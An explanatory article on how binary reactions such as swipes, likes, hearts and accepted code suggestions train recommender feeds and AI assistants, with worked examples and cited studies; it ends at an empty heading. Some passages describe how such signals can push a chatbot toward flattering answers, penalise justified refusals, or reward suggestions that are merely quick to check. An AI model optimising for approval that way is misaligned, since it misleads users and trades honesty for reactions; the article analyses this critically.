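# Binary swipe feedback as a training signal for personalized AI systems

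## What is a one-bit reaction?

A one-bit reaction is a response that software records as one of two values, such as like or skip, thumb up or thumb down, or accept or reject. Video feeds, dating apps, streaming services and AI assistants all collect these reactions. Companies use them to decide what each person sees next and to train their models. The dating app Tinder counted 1.4 billion swipes a day in 2016 (VentureBeat, 2016).

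Suppose a programmer called Ruth spends an evening with four of these products. She opens TikTok, watches a cooking video for about a second and swipes it away. On Tinder, she swipes right on a stranger's photograph. She asks Meta's chatbot to help with a birthday message and likes the draft, so she holds her finger on it and picks a heart. Then she works in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model, and presses Tab to accept a line the model suggested.

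Tinder's record is the simplest. Right means interested, left means not, and two people who both swipe right can chat. For the chatbot, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) labels a reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, so a reply that Ruth hated and one that she read with mild interest both become 0. Cursor logs whether she took or rejected the suggestion, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by its engineers Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. The TikTok swipe is the least clear of the four, because the app can time how long she stayed, and turning a time into "skipped" means choosing a cut-off. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts that skipped after 0.2 to 2 seconds. TikTok's engineers may use a different cut-off, or keep the time itself.

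One bit is also the most information a yes-or-no answer can carry on average, and it carries that much only when both answers are equally likely. If *p* is the chance of a yes, the average is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits. For *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders*, Stoikov and Wen (2021) built a music app in which people like or dislike short clips and cannot skip them. Likes made up 39% of the ratings, or about 0.96 bits per rating. Meta's users gave a heart to roughly 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, which gives about 0.01 bits per message.

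### From the thumb to the swipe

Approval buttons appeared on television remotes before they appeared on social media. TiVo, a maker of digital video recorders, had a thumbs-up button on its remote controls in the early 2000s, according to Liedtke (2025), in *The Like button almost didn’t make it onto Facebook*. On 18 May 2005 Bob Goodson, who worked at the review site Yelp, sketched a thumb up and a thumb down for restaurant reviews, but Yelp chose buttons marked "useful", "funny" and "cool" instead. FriendFeed, a small social network, later introduced a Like in the form of a blue text link. The Next Web's *After 10 years the Like Button still gets a thumbs up* (2017) dates it to 30 October 2007. Facebook followed on 9 February 2009, after Mark Zuckerberg had resisted for nearly two years because he feared clutter and triviality. The company soon found that likes helped it identify individual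 people's interests and so sell targeted advertising.

Tinder added the swipe after the app launched. Its original patent application, filed in December 2008, described users pressing buttons and did not mention swiping, according to WTOP's *Before ‘swipe right, swipe left,’ see what Tinder’s inventors had in mind* (2024). The app came out for the iPhone in September 2012. Its owner, Match Group (2018), stated in a lawsuit against the rival app Bumble that the earliest versions had no swipe, and dated its first commercial use of the word to about 28 March 2013. This fits the account of Tinder's co-founder Jonathan Badeen, who told a VentureBeat conference that he had devised the gesture in the autumn of 2012 and worked on it for six months. Badeen didn't want people to have to hit a small target with a finger. He had pictured a stack of cards divided into piles for yes, no and maybe, but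 swiping left or right records only a yes or a no.

Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) reported that Netflix had replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down by 5 April 2017. Netflix had tested the change on hundreds of thousands of users the year before, and thumbs drew 200% more ratings than stars, according to Samuelson's *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (2017). In Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, product director Cameron Johnson said stars confused people because shopping sites had taught them to see stars as a review for other customers, whereas they saw a thumb as a way to tell the system about their own taste. A star rating can carry up to 2.3 bits and a thumb only one, but three times as many ratings could still give Netflix more information in total.

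When people don't use a button or gesture to give a verdict, a no is much harder to detect. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes this problem in a television recommender built only from viewing records. Someone who never watched a programme might have disliked it, been out that night, or never heard of it. A feed that shows one full-screen video at a time removes most of that doubt, because a person who swipes a video away has at least been shown it.

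TikTok first described its feed publicly in June 2020 (Tech Brew, *TikTok Provides Details on Recommendation System*, 2020). In a later copy of that description, TikTok (2023) wrote that people's interactions help the system estimate what they like and what they would "prefer to skip". Common Sense Media (2024), a group that rates technology for families, lists skipping among the signals the feed may use. The feed's behaviour is better evidence than either description. Kaplan and colleagues found that the feed showed less of a topic to accounts that had skipped every video on it.

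It is less clear when thumbs ratings first appeared on chatbot answers. According to *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop*, a survey by Wang, Choi and colleagues (2021), researchers had built experimental dialogue systems by 2017 and 2018 that let users respond with "agree" or "reject". Wang, Choi and colleagues concluded that such responses are easy to collect but can oversimplify what a person means, because they leave out everything between the two options. By 2025, Meta's chatbot offered a thumbs up, a thumbs down and a heart.

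### Explicit, implicit and deliberate

Engineers usually sort reactions by whether the person meant them as feedback. *Explicit feedback* is a reaction given to rate an item or steer the system, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a tap on "Not Interested". *Implicit feedback* is a reaction the system infers from ordinary behaviour, such as watching a video to the end or swiping it away. Hu and colleagues counted TiVo thumbs and Netflix stars as explicit, and purchases, browsing and mouse movements as implicit.

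They also warned that implicit signals are noisy, because the buyer may have wanted a gift and the viewer may be asleep. Five stars express strong liking, but a high viewing count, as for a series watched every week, mainly makes it more certain that the viewer likes the series at all. It doesn't measure how much she likes it, since her favorite film may be one she sees only once.

Researchers disagree about whether the most familiar reaction, the like, is explicit or implicit feedback. Kaplan and colleagues call a like explicit. Han and colleagues call a heart implicit, even though the user has to hold a finger on the message and choose the heart. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) also count likes as implicit in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*.

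Likes and hearts can reasonably be classed as either explicit or implicit feedback. Stoikov and Wen call feedback explicit if the person acts in order to give an opinion on the item's quality. By that definition, a like meant to encourage a friend is implicit, and so perhaps are many of Meta's hearts, which people often use to end a conversation warmly. Meta's researchers were also contrasting ordinary users with paid annotators who follow written guidelines, and a heart looks casual by comparison. A simpler convention classifies feedback by the purpose of the control, which makes thumbs, likes and hearts all explicit. A finding that "explicit feedback works better" is therefore hard to interpret without checking what the researchers counted as explicit.

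Li and colleagues describe a third kind of feedback that the two-way split misses. They call it *intentional implicit feedback*, meaning ordinary behaviour that people use deliberately to steer their feed. Of the 34 users they interviewed from Chinese platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, 20 ignored posts or swiped past them for this purpose. Someone who swipes past a cooking video out of boredom and someone who does it to see fewer cooking videos can leave identical records.

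### The terms that recur

A *recommender system* is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, like the one behind Ruth's TikTok feed. A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained model, that a system uses to choose its next output or recommendation. In Ruth's code editor, the policy is the model that determines whether to suggest a line after she types a character, and which line to suggest.

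A *reward model* is trained to predict how a person would react to an output, and its prediction is then used as a training score. For example, it might predict a 2% chance that a person would give a draft birthday message a heart. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that score higher. If programmers accept short suggestions and reject long ones, a code model trained this way will gradually make shorter suggestions.

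In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. For example, a streaming service might have some members rate shows with stars and others with a thumbs up or down. *Engagement* is how much people use a product, as measured by clicks, likes, watch time and similar data.

Three more terms concern what people want, and much of the argument over one-bit reactions depends on distinguishing them. A *revealed preference* is what observers infer a person wants from their behavior. If Ruth watches celebrity gossip every night, her revealed preference is for gossip. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked, and Ruth may well say documentaries. According to Tubefilter, Todd Yellin, then Netflix's vice president of product, described this kind of gap when the company dropped its star ratings, noting a big disconnect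 between how people rated films and what they watched.

A *reflective preference* is what a person wants after considering their goals and how they wish to spend their time. Someone who has decided to stop watching sports betting videos still has that preference on an evening when they watch three in a row. Kaplan and colleagues, who included betting among their test topics, use "relapse" for a return to an interest that the user had been trying to curb. A stated preference may not be reflective, because people can also answer surveys without thinking. Reflective preferences most often conflict with *impulse*, a fast reaction that the person may not endorse on reflection.

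### One reaction, three uses

A company can use the same tap to learn one person's taste, train a model that everyone shares, or judge whether a new version of the product is better. It can do all three at once, but a wrong tap causes a different kind of harm in each case.

Netflix's thumbs up and thumbs down ratings are an example of feedback used to learn one person's taste. A thumbs down removes the title from that member's home page, though she can still find it by searching. If she taps it by mistake, only her own home page loses the title, and in principle she can correct the rating with another tap. However, one person supplies very little data. If a service has ten ratings from her and one is a mistake, a tenth of its evidence about her taste is wrong, and other people's ratings can't reveal which one.

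Cursor and Meta pool reactions from many people to train a shared model. Random slips mostly cancel out among millions of reactions, but more data doesn't remove errors that lean in one direction. Suppose 60% of readers value a candid answer and 55% value a flattering one. If one reader in ten presses the wrong button regardless of the answer, the recorded rates are 58% and 54%, and the candid answer still rates higher. If nobody slips, but a fifth of those who value the candid answer don't press anything because it contained bad news, its rate falls to 48% and training favours the flattering answer.

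Han and colleagues found a milder version of this. Their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. Voluntary ratings are also biased. Stoikov and Wen point out that people tend to rate when they feel strongly, and that they rate more of what they like than of what they dislike. When a model is shared, such errors affect everyone who uses it, including people who have never given feedback.

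When reactions decide which version of a product to release, only the difference between versions matters, so a bias that affects both equally does little harm. The comparison can mislead when a new version changes how readily people react. In Netflix's test, thumbs drew three times as many ratings as stars. This is good evidence that people understood thumbs better or found them less trouble, but not, by itself, that they enjoyed the recommended films more.

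The stakes are also higher because one decision determines which model every user gets. Meta's researchers propose holding back chatbot models that their reward model predicts will earn fewer hearts, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. If hearts are a poor guide to quality, the company may withhold a better model or release a worse one, and Ruth can't reverse that decision by tapping again.

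## How does a feed learn from likes and skips?

After each video, a feed turns the viewer's response into a label, usually 1 or 0, and uses it to update its estimates of the viewer's taste and the video's appeal. A model then predicts how the viewer would react to other videos. A formula combines those predictions into one score per video, and the videos with the highest scores go to the front of the queue. The feed also occasionally shows videos with low or uncertain scores to test its predictions.

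### Turning behaviour into a label

When a user taps the heart, the video is labeled 1. Labeling a swipe requires a cut-off for watch time, and the label can depend on where engineers set it. Suppose they label a video 1 if the user watches at least half of it and 0 otherwise. If she watches all of a 15-second clip and one minute of a three-minute recipe video, the clip gets a 1 and the recipe gets a 0, even though she watched the recipe for four times as long. If the cut-off were 30 seconds instead, both labels would flip, and the clip could get a 1 only if she replayed it.

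In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off at the average share of a video that each person watches. They studied a Chinese streaming service where people click a thumbnail to start a video. Suppose Ruth watches 40% of a video on average. If she opens a video and watches past the 40% mark, it becomes a positive example. If she stops before then, it becomes an example of *tolerance*, the researchers' term for continuing with something one doesn't really want. Videos she never opens become negative examples. This rule works for both patient and impatient people. But some videos will always fall below a person's average, so the system will record some tolerance even in a week when Ruth enjoys everything.

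In *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), Chang, Montazer and other engineers at YouTube Shorts keep more detail by sorting watch time into several ranges and also training on completion, likes, dislikes, shares and survey answers. When a label is missing, they leave it out of the calculation instead of counting it as a no.

### Updating the estimates

The simplest version of the learning step has a single number, a "cooking" weight *w* for Ruth. The model converts it into the probability that she will like a cooking video:

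*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*))

After each reaction, the model corrects the weight in proportion to its error:

new *w* = old *w* + step size × (*y* − *p*)

Here *y* is 1 for a like and 0 for a skip. In this example, the weight starts at 0, which predicts a like with probability 0.50, and the step size is 0.4. Ruth likes a cooking video, so the weight rises by 0.4 × (1 − 0.50) to 0.20, and the next prediction is 0.55. She then skips another cooking video, so the weight falls by 0.4 × 0.55, or 0.22, to about −0.02, and the prediction drops to 0.495.

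The like and the skip didn't quite cancel out. By the time Ruth skipped, the model rated a like as slightly more likely than a skip, so the skip produced a larger error and a larger correction than the like had. If she had skipped first and then liked, the weight would have ended at +0.02. Repeated skips change the prediction much faster. Five in a row from the start would take it from 0.50 to 0.31, which fits what Kaplan and colleagues saw on TikTok when their automated accounts skipped every video on a topic.

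The rule for making labels matters more than the order. Suppose that instead of starting with a like, Ruth opened a one-minute cooking video and left after 12 seconds, half the share of a video she usually watches. A system that counts every click as a success would move the weight from 0 to 0.20. Zou and colleagues tested two alternatives. One treats tolerance as a negative, which would move the weight to −0.20. The other treats it as a weak positive and multiplies its influence by a factor β between 0 and 1, which is smaller the further people fall below their usual share. If half her usual share gave a β of 0.5, the weight would move to 0.10.

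Real feeds store many numbers for each person and each item. For their music app Piki, Stoikov and Wen gave every listener and every song a list of 20 numbers. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a higher total means a better predicted match. Training finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, so nobody has to decide that one entry stands for jazz and another for sad lyrics. A like moves the listener's numbers towards the song's and the song's towards the listener's. The song's numbers are also used to predict other listeners' matches, so one person's likes affect what other people hear.

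### Combining predictions into a ranking

A feed usually predicts several reactions at once, and someone has to decide how much each is worth. X, formerly Twitter, has published how it does this. In the notes that accompany its code, X explains that its "For You" feed combines posts from accounts a person follows with posts from the rest of the network. For the second group, according to *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*, a search first cuts the whole network down to a few thousand candidates. A model then predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with each post, and the feed adds them up:

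score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, according to the Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"; Antipov, 2026). The release also included the feed's filters and model configuration (Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). X has changed the weights several times since. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each new version of the code with the help of an AI model, listed the following weights in early December 2026 (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

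| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.274 |
| Staying at least 10 seconds after a click | 0.385 extra |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 |

Suppose the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like from Ruth and a 0.05% chance of a "not interested" tap. Counting only those two reactions, its score is 0.071 − 0.028, or 0.043. Another post has a 15% chance of a like but a 0.3% chance of "not interested", so it scores 0.106 − 0.167, or −0.061. The feed ranks the second post lower even though it is more likely to get a like. The weights multiply predictions, so the feed can rank both posts before Ruth taps anything. The model learned to make these predictions from her earlier taps and other people's.

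X chooses the weights and can revise them without learning anything new about its users. Between August and December, Mick's figure for "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72. The value of a copied link fell from 40 likes in Antipov's report to about 28 in Mick's figures. Such changes aren't new. In 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out at the time that platforms often adjust such weights, and that X had already updated the file once.

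X has also begun to deal with authors who tailor their posts to the scoring formula. It labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and its code describes a rule that stops predicted replies from raising those posts' scores. Mick thinks the rule is probably live but couldn't confirm it, because one switch isn't in the public code.

A feed that always picked the highest score could stop learning about some topics. After Ruth's like and skip, her weight for cooking is 0.495. As long as enough other topics stay above that, the feed never shows her cooking again, and the weight stays based on only two reactions. Engineers therefore add some *exploration*, which means showing items whose scores are too low to be picked otherwise. X shows strangers some new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers, at around the sixteenth position in the feed. Each post has two hours or 200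 views to qualify, and early likes help determine which posts get the trial. Piki picks 34% of its songs at random.

### How much a reaction can teach

A less expected reaction carries more information. An event of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so if Ruth likes one video in ten, a like carries 3.3 bits and a skip only 0.15. By the entropy formula in the previous section, that averages 0.47 bits per reaction, compared with 1 bit when likes and skips are equally common. At the 0.1% rate of Meta's hearts, the average is about 0.011 bits, so nearly 90 such reactions carry as much information as one reaction from an even split.

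Similarly, once the prediction has fallen to 0.10, a like moves the cooking weight by 0.36, while another skip moves it by only 0.04.

Complaint buttons are near the bottom of this scale. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, studied a month of records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. Only about 29% of people tapped "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once. Of those who did, 60% flagged at most one video per thousand they saw. De Toni and colleagues suspect that the menus put people off, since flagging takes several taps and swiping takes one. The rarity of complaints also helps explain the large negative weights at X. Even with a weight of −55.72, a 0.1% chance of "not interested" cancels out only an 8% chance of a like.

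All these figures are upper limits because they assume that nobody taps by accident. Suppose a share *e* of reactions flips at random, likes into skips and skips into likes. If a share *r* of viewers truly like a video, the recorded like rate becomes *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *r*. With 30% of reactions flipped, a video that 60% of viewers like has a recorded like rate of 54%, and one that 50% like stays at 50%, so the gap between them shrinks from ten percentage points to four.

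Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of reactions, so a gap 2.5 times smaller takes 2.5², or about six, times as many reactions to detect. In general, the factor is 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the fraction of reactions that flip. It is 1.6 when a tenth of reactions flip, and when half flip, no amount of data is enough. The formula is most accurate when likes and skips are fairly balanced. If likes are rare, false likes far outnumber real ones, and telling a 1% like rate from a 2% rate would take about 90 times as many reactions at the same 30% error.

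A platform can usually collect six times as many reactions to train a shared model, but one person can't easily provide that many. If 50 clean reactions would have shown whether Ruth likes cooking videos, it would take about 300 noisy ones, and her interests may change before she has given them all.

### Errors that more data can't remove

With a million reactions, the sampling error on a like rate near 50% is about 0.05 percentage points, but a systematic error that inflates the rate by four points would not shrink.

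The feed's own choices cause one such error, since Ruth can only react to what it shows her. Suppose a catalogue has 100 cooking videos, of which she would like 60, and 100 gardening videos, of which she would like 30. She would therefore like 45% of the catalogue. The feed has learned that she prefers cooking, so it shows her 90 cooking videos and 10 gardening videos. She likes 54 of the cooking videos and 3 of the gardening ones, so her observed like rate is 57%.

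*Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects for this by dividing each like by the probability that the feed would show that video. The 54 cooking likes become 54 / 0.9 = 60, and the 3 gardening likes become 3 / 0.1 = 30. That makes 90 likes across 200 videos, or 45%, which is the correct like rate.

The correction is unbiased, but its estimates can vary widely by chance. Every gardening like now counts as ten, so if Ruth had liked four of those videos instead of three, the estimate would have risen to 50%. The correction also requires knowing how likely the feed was to show each item. A platform can log these probabilities when it picks items at random with known odds. Otherwise it has to estimate them, and any error carries over into the result. If the feed would never have shown Ruth a gardening video, the probability is zero and there are no reactions to reweight. The platform can get that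 missing data only through exploration, which here means showing her some gardening videos.

The same arithmetic works for position on the screen. Suppose 80% of visitors to a streaming service look at the first film in a row and 20% look at the fifth. If 10% of people who notice a film would play it, then 8% of visitors play it in the first slot and 2% in the fifth. Dividing those rates by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 10% in both cases. A feed that shows one full-screen video at a time has no screen positions to correct for, though the time of day and the previous video may still affect how Ruth reacts.

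Treating a missing rating as a dislike causes problems. Stoikov and Wen trained the same kind of model on Piki's data in two ways. One version learned from likes and treated unrated songs as dislikes, while the other learned from likes and real dislikes. They then checked each version's recommendations against ratings they had held back. Listeners had liked 50.1% of the songs recommended by the first version and 59.6% of those recommended by the second. Across all Piki ratings, 39% were likes. The improvement was about the same for famous and lesser-known artists. The second version both gained real dislikes and lost the false ones, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

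Treating the absence of a complaint as approval is just as risky. On Kuaishou, people watched about the same share of the videos they flagged as of the videos they didn't, so a model trained only on the share watched could not have distinguished the two. De Toni and colleagues also looked at videos that people didn't flag the first time they saw them but did the second time. The average watch time was 0.5 seconds on the first viewing and 10.7 on the second. The researchers suggest that people may examine a video more carefully before they report it. A feed that treated longer watch time as a sign of interest would have counted the second viewing in the video's favor, even though the viewer flagged it.

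Even a perfectly recorded reaction can have several motives. Chang and colleagues note that a long view may reflect enjoyment or passive watching. A short one may mean that the viewer disliked the video, got what she needed quickly, or was looking for something else. Ruth might skip a recipe because she already knows enough to cook it, or leave a celebrity clip running on an impulse she wouldn't defend afterwards. Inverse-propensity weighting doesn't resolve this ambiguity, since the feed showed her the item and she did react to it.

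### Separating interest from video length

Raw watch time favours long videos, and the share of a video watched favours short ones. Chang and colleagues tried to remove this bias on YouTube Shorts with a two-part model. The first part predicts behaviour from only the video's length, the context of the session and the viewer's general tendency to react. The second part uses all the system's data about the viewer and the video, and is trained to account for only the behaviour that the first part can't predict.

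Suppose people in Ruth's situation typically watch 20% of a three-minute video and 90% of a 15-second one. Ruth watched one minute of the three-minute recipe video, a third of its length, which is more than expected, while her finishing the 15-second clip provides little new information.

The model summarises the remaining data in three scores: how much the person watches, how readily she responds, and whether her response is positive or negative. Chang and colleagues leave responsiveness out of the ranking and use only the other two scores, because someone who reacts strongly might be delighted or furious.

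Chang and colleagues compared the new model with the one YouTube was already using. On a scale of ranking accuracy where 1 is perfect, the score for predicting likes rose from 0.25 to 0.32. The score for dislikes rose from 0.004 to 0.005, which is still very poor. The new model was slightly worse overall at predicting whether people would finish a video. It did better on videos longer than a minute and worse on shorter ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the old model had relied on people's tendency to finish short videos. That is plausible, but an inferior model would also be less accurate on short videos.

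The live experiment is better evidence. In a 14-day A/B test, YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment rose by 2.67%, with no notable change in the measures the company watches for side effects. Chang and colleagues don't define the enjoyment measure, so it is hard to say how much of the gain viewers would recognise as enjoyment.

In one study, length, context and the viewer's habits predicted likes with an accuracy of 0.19, while the part of the model meant to capture preference reached only 0.07 by itself. Together they reached 0.32. Likes evidently depend a great deal on who the viewer is and how freely that person gives them, even though a like seems much clearer than a swipe.

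### Hesitation before a skip

When someone watches 12 seconds of a video and then leaves, they may have spent most of that time deciding whether to keep watching. Zou and colleagues ran two surveys of users through a Chinese website for software developers, with 5,556 valid responses to the first and 2,879 to the second. About 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. When asked about spending considerable time on something and then finding it uninteresting, 59% said they felt frustrated, annoyed or that they had wasted their time. 88% agreed that watching far less of a video than usual suggests a lack of real interest.

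These answers support the idea behind the tolerance label but don't validate it for any particular video. Respondents judged a general description, and the wording of the questions made the expected answer fairly obvious. Asking people about a video they had just left would be a stronger check.

The researchers then examined records from Kuaishou and the shopping site Taobao. On Taobao, people who often clicked on products without buying or saving them were more likely to become less active the following week. People who watched smaller shares of videos on Kuaishou showed a similar pattern. Tolerance may make people less active, but someone who is already tired of an app will also watch less of each video, and the researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using these records.

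Zou and colleagues ran A/B tests on the streaming service, with 80,000 users in each experimental group. They changed only how the ranking model labelled clicks that led to below-average viewing, treating them as negatives in one round and as weak positives in another. Over seven days, the share of users who returned the next day rose by an average of 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in the other, while total viewing time fell. For comparison, they cite earlier attempts to improve retention on other platforms, which gained about 0.06% and 0.65%.

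Viewing time fell, so a company that judged the change by watch time would have rejected it. Zou and colleagues suggest that sessions got shorter because people wasted less time on videos they didn't want. That fits the higher return rate, but the test lasted only a week, and people also return to apps out of habit. The result shows that a different label can bring more people back the next day, but not that they were more satisfied.

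*Short Video Segment-level User Dynamic Interests Modeling in Personalized Recommendation* (Ling, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns from when a viewer skips. The model divides a video into equal segments and estimates the viewer's interest in each, using the segment's images and the viewer's history. The only direct evidence is the segment in which the viewer left. A ten-segment video has eleven possible outcomes, including watching to the end, so the record could in principle carry up to 3.5 bits instead of one. The model also accounts for the tendency of interest to change as a video goes on, regardless of its content. Otherwise it might attribute the skip to the last scene watched when the viewer was simply getting bored. The skip still shows only where the viewer left, and the reason may lie several seconds earlier or outside the video.

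### Improving the reaction when the app collects it

Besides correcting the data an ordinary app has already recorded, designers can change the interface so that reactions are easier to interpret. Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018), in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, tested this with 578 people who each had to choose a film to watch. Some saw only posters, while others also saw the year, genre and star rating. Some could open a longer description by hovering over a film, and others had to click. The researchers reasoned that people who already know the genre are less likely to open the description of a film they would never watch, so opening one becomes a better sign of interest. They found that such design choices could improve the data without making the experience worse, and that the right design also reduced mental effort.

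Piki makes people listen to part of a song before they can rate it. It plays a 30-second clip that starts 40 seconds into the song. The dislike button unlocks after 3 seconds, the like button after 6 and the "superlike" button after 12. Listeners can't search for songs, and they receive a small payment for each set of ratings they complete. Stoikov and Wen wanted every song to get a fair chance, and they wanted a like to take some time so that people would give it only to music that held their attention.

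This design removes several of the errors described above. Every clip a listener rates gets a yes or a no, so the model never has to infer anything from silence. Listeners don't choose which songs to rate, and a third of the songs are chosen at random, which gives unfamiliar music a chance. A song that plays unnoticed in the background can't be counted as liked, because the listener has to press a button.

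But the delays may themselves bias ratings towards dislike. A listener who has no opinion, or who mainly wants the payment, can finish fastest by pressing dislike after 3 seconds. On Piki, 61% of ratings are dislikes, though the true share could be just as high, since a third of the songs are random and most people don't like most music. Stoikov and Wen didn't test a version without the delays, so their data can't show whether the delays made the ratings more honest or only made likes rarer.

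## How does an AI assistant learn from thumbs, hearts and accepted suggestions?

An AI assistant writes something new each time, whereas a feed picks from existing videos, so a reaction has to change how likely the model is to write similar things. Developers can reward the model directly whenever someone accepts its output. They can also reward it based on a reward model's scores, or train it on stored answers that people marked as good or bad.

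### Rewarding accepted suggestions directly

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer's next action is often impossible to predict, and a wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

In 2022, GitHub's Copilot, a rival of Cursor, used a separate filter to block suggestions that scored below 15%, according to an analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite. Its score was based on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Cursor's engineers wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they used a *policy gradient*, a form of reinforcement learning that directly adjusts how likely the model is to take each action.

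In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show a suggestion only above that point. The same method works for any threshold *t*, with a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

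To see how the reward changes the model, suppose a single weight *w* controls whether it shows Ruth one kind of suggestion, and that it does so with probability *q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*)). After showing one, training updates the weight:

new *w* = old *w* + step size × reward × (1 − *q*)

With *q* at 0.5 and a step size of 0.4, an acceptance raises *w* by 0.15 and a rejection lowers it by 0.05. If Ruth accepts one suggestion in four, the changes cancel out. Over ten suggestions, *w* rises by about 0.30 if she accepts four and falls by about 0.30 if she accepts one. When the model shows nothing, the reward is 0 and *w* doesn't change, even if Ruth would have welcomed some help.

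This calculation works only with reactions to the current model. Suppose the old model suggested a single line 90% of the time and a whole block of code 10% of the time, and the updated model suggests each half the time. In the old records, blocks have only a fifth of the influence they should have. Inverse-propensity weighting could correct for this, but it would make the estimates noisier. Cursor instead releases each updated model to users and collects new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round. At 400 million requests a day, the model handles about 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

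C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (12 September 2025) reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if programmers used to accept 30 of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

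A stricter filter could also have raised the accept rate, but it would normally have blocked some suggestions that people wanted. Cutting a fifth of the suggestions while keeping the number of acceptances level is therefore a real improvement. The engineers' figures don't show whether programmers kept the code they accepted or finished their work sooner.

The definition of a rejection also affects what the model learns. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open imitation of Cursor's system, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 12 seconds checking a long suggestion and then accepts it, it has already counted as a rejection. A model trained on such labels could learn to favour suggestions that people can check quickly.

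### Training a model to predict hearts

Cursor gets a usable reaction to most of the suggestions it shows. Users give a heart to only about one in a thousand messages from Meta's chatbot, so Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one.

To check whether hearts were linked to people coming back, the researchers first compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, allowing for differences such as how many prompts each person had sent. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with a heart went with 8% higher odds of returning. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower. An 8% rise in the odds is small. It would turn a 50% chance of returning into about 52%. The link also doesn't show that earning more hearts would bring more people back, because someone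 who already likes the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

The training data consisted of one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and its label. A random batch of 100 messages would usually contain no hearts, so Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts to 10%, which gave them 100,000 positive examples. Collecting that many at the natural rate would take about 100 million messages.

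They used a version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, with 8 billion weights, and replaced the layer that picks the next word with one that outputs a single probability. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to the error in this probability, as in the update to Ruth's cooking weight. Because hearts were heavily overrepresented in the training data, the scores are better for comparing replies than for estimating the true chance of a heart. Before the chatbot was trained on hearts, its replies scored 0.022 on average, about 22 times the real rate of hearts.

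The reward model passed two tests. In the first, it scored a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't 85% of the time. In the second, Han and colleagues used it to score replies to the same 10,000 prompts from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts, which Meta had measured in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end would make the score useful for comparing new versions.

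A heart at the end of a long chat may be for something the chatbot wrote earlier. Hearts also come from separate conversations, so the reward model is never trained on a liked and a disliked answer to the same prompt. To measure how much this lack of pairs matters, Han and colleagues used a public dataset in which people had chosen between two answers. They discarded one answer from each pair and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This is encouraging, but the labels came from people who had compared two answers, so they were probably cleaner than hearts.

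### More hearts and more goodbyes

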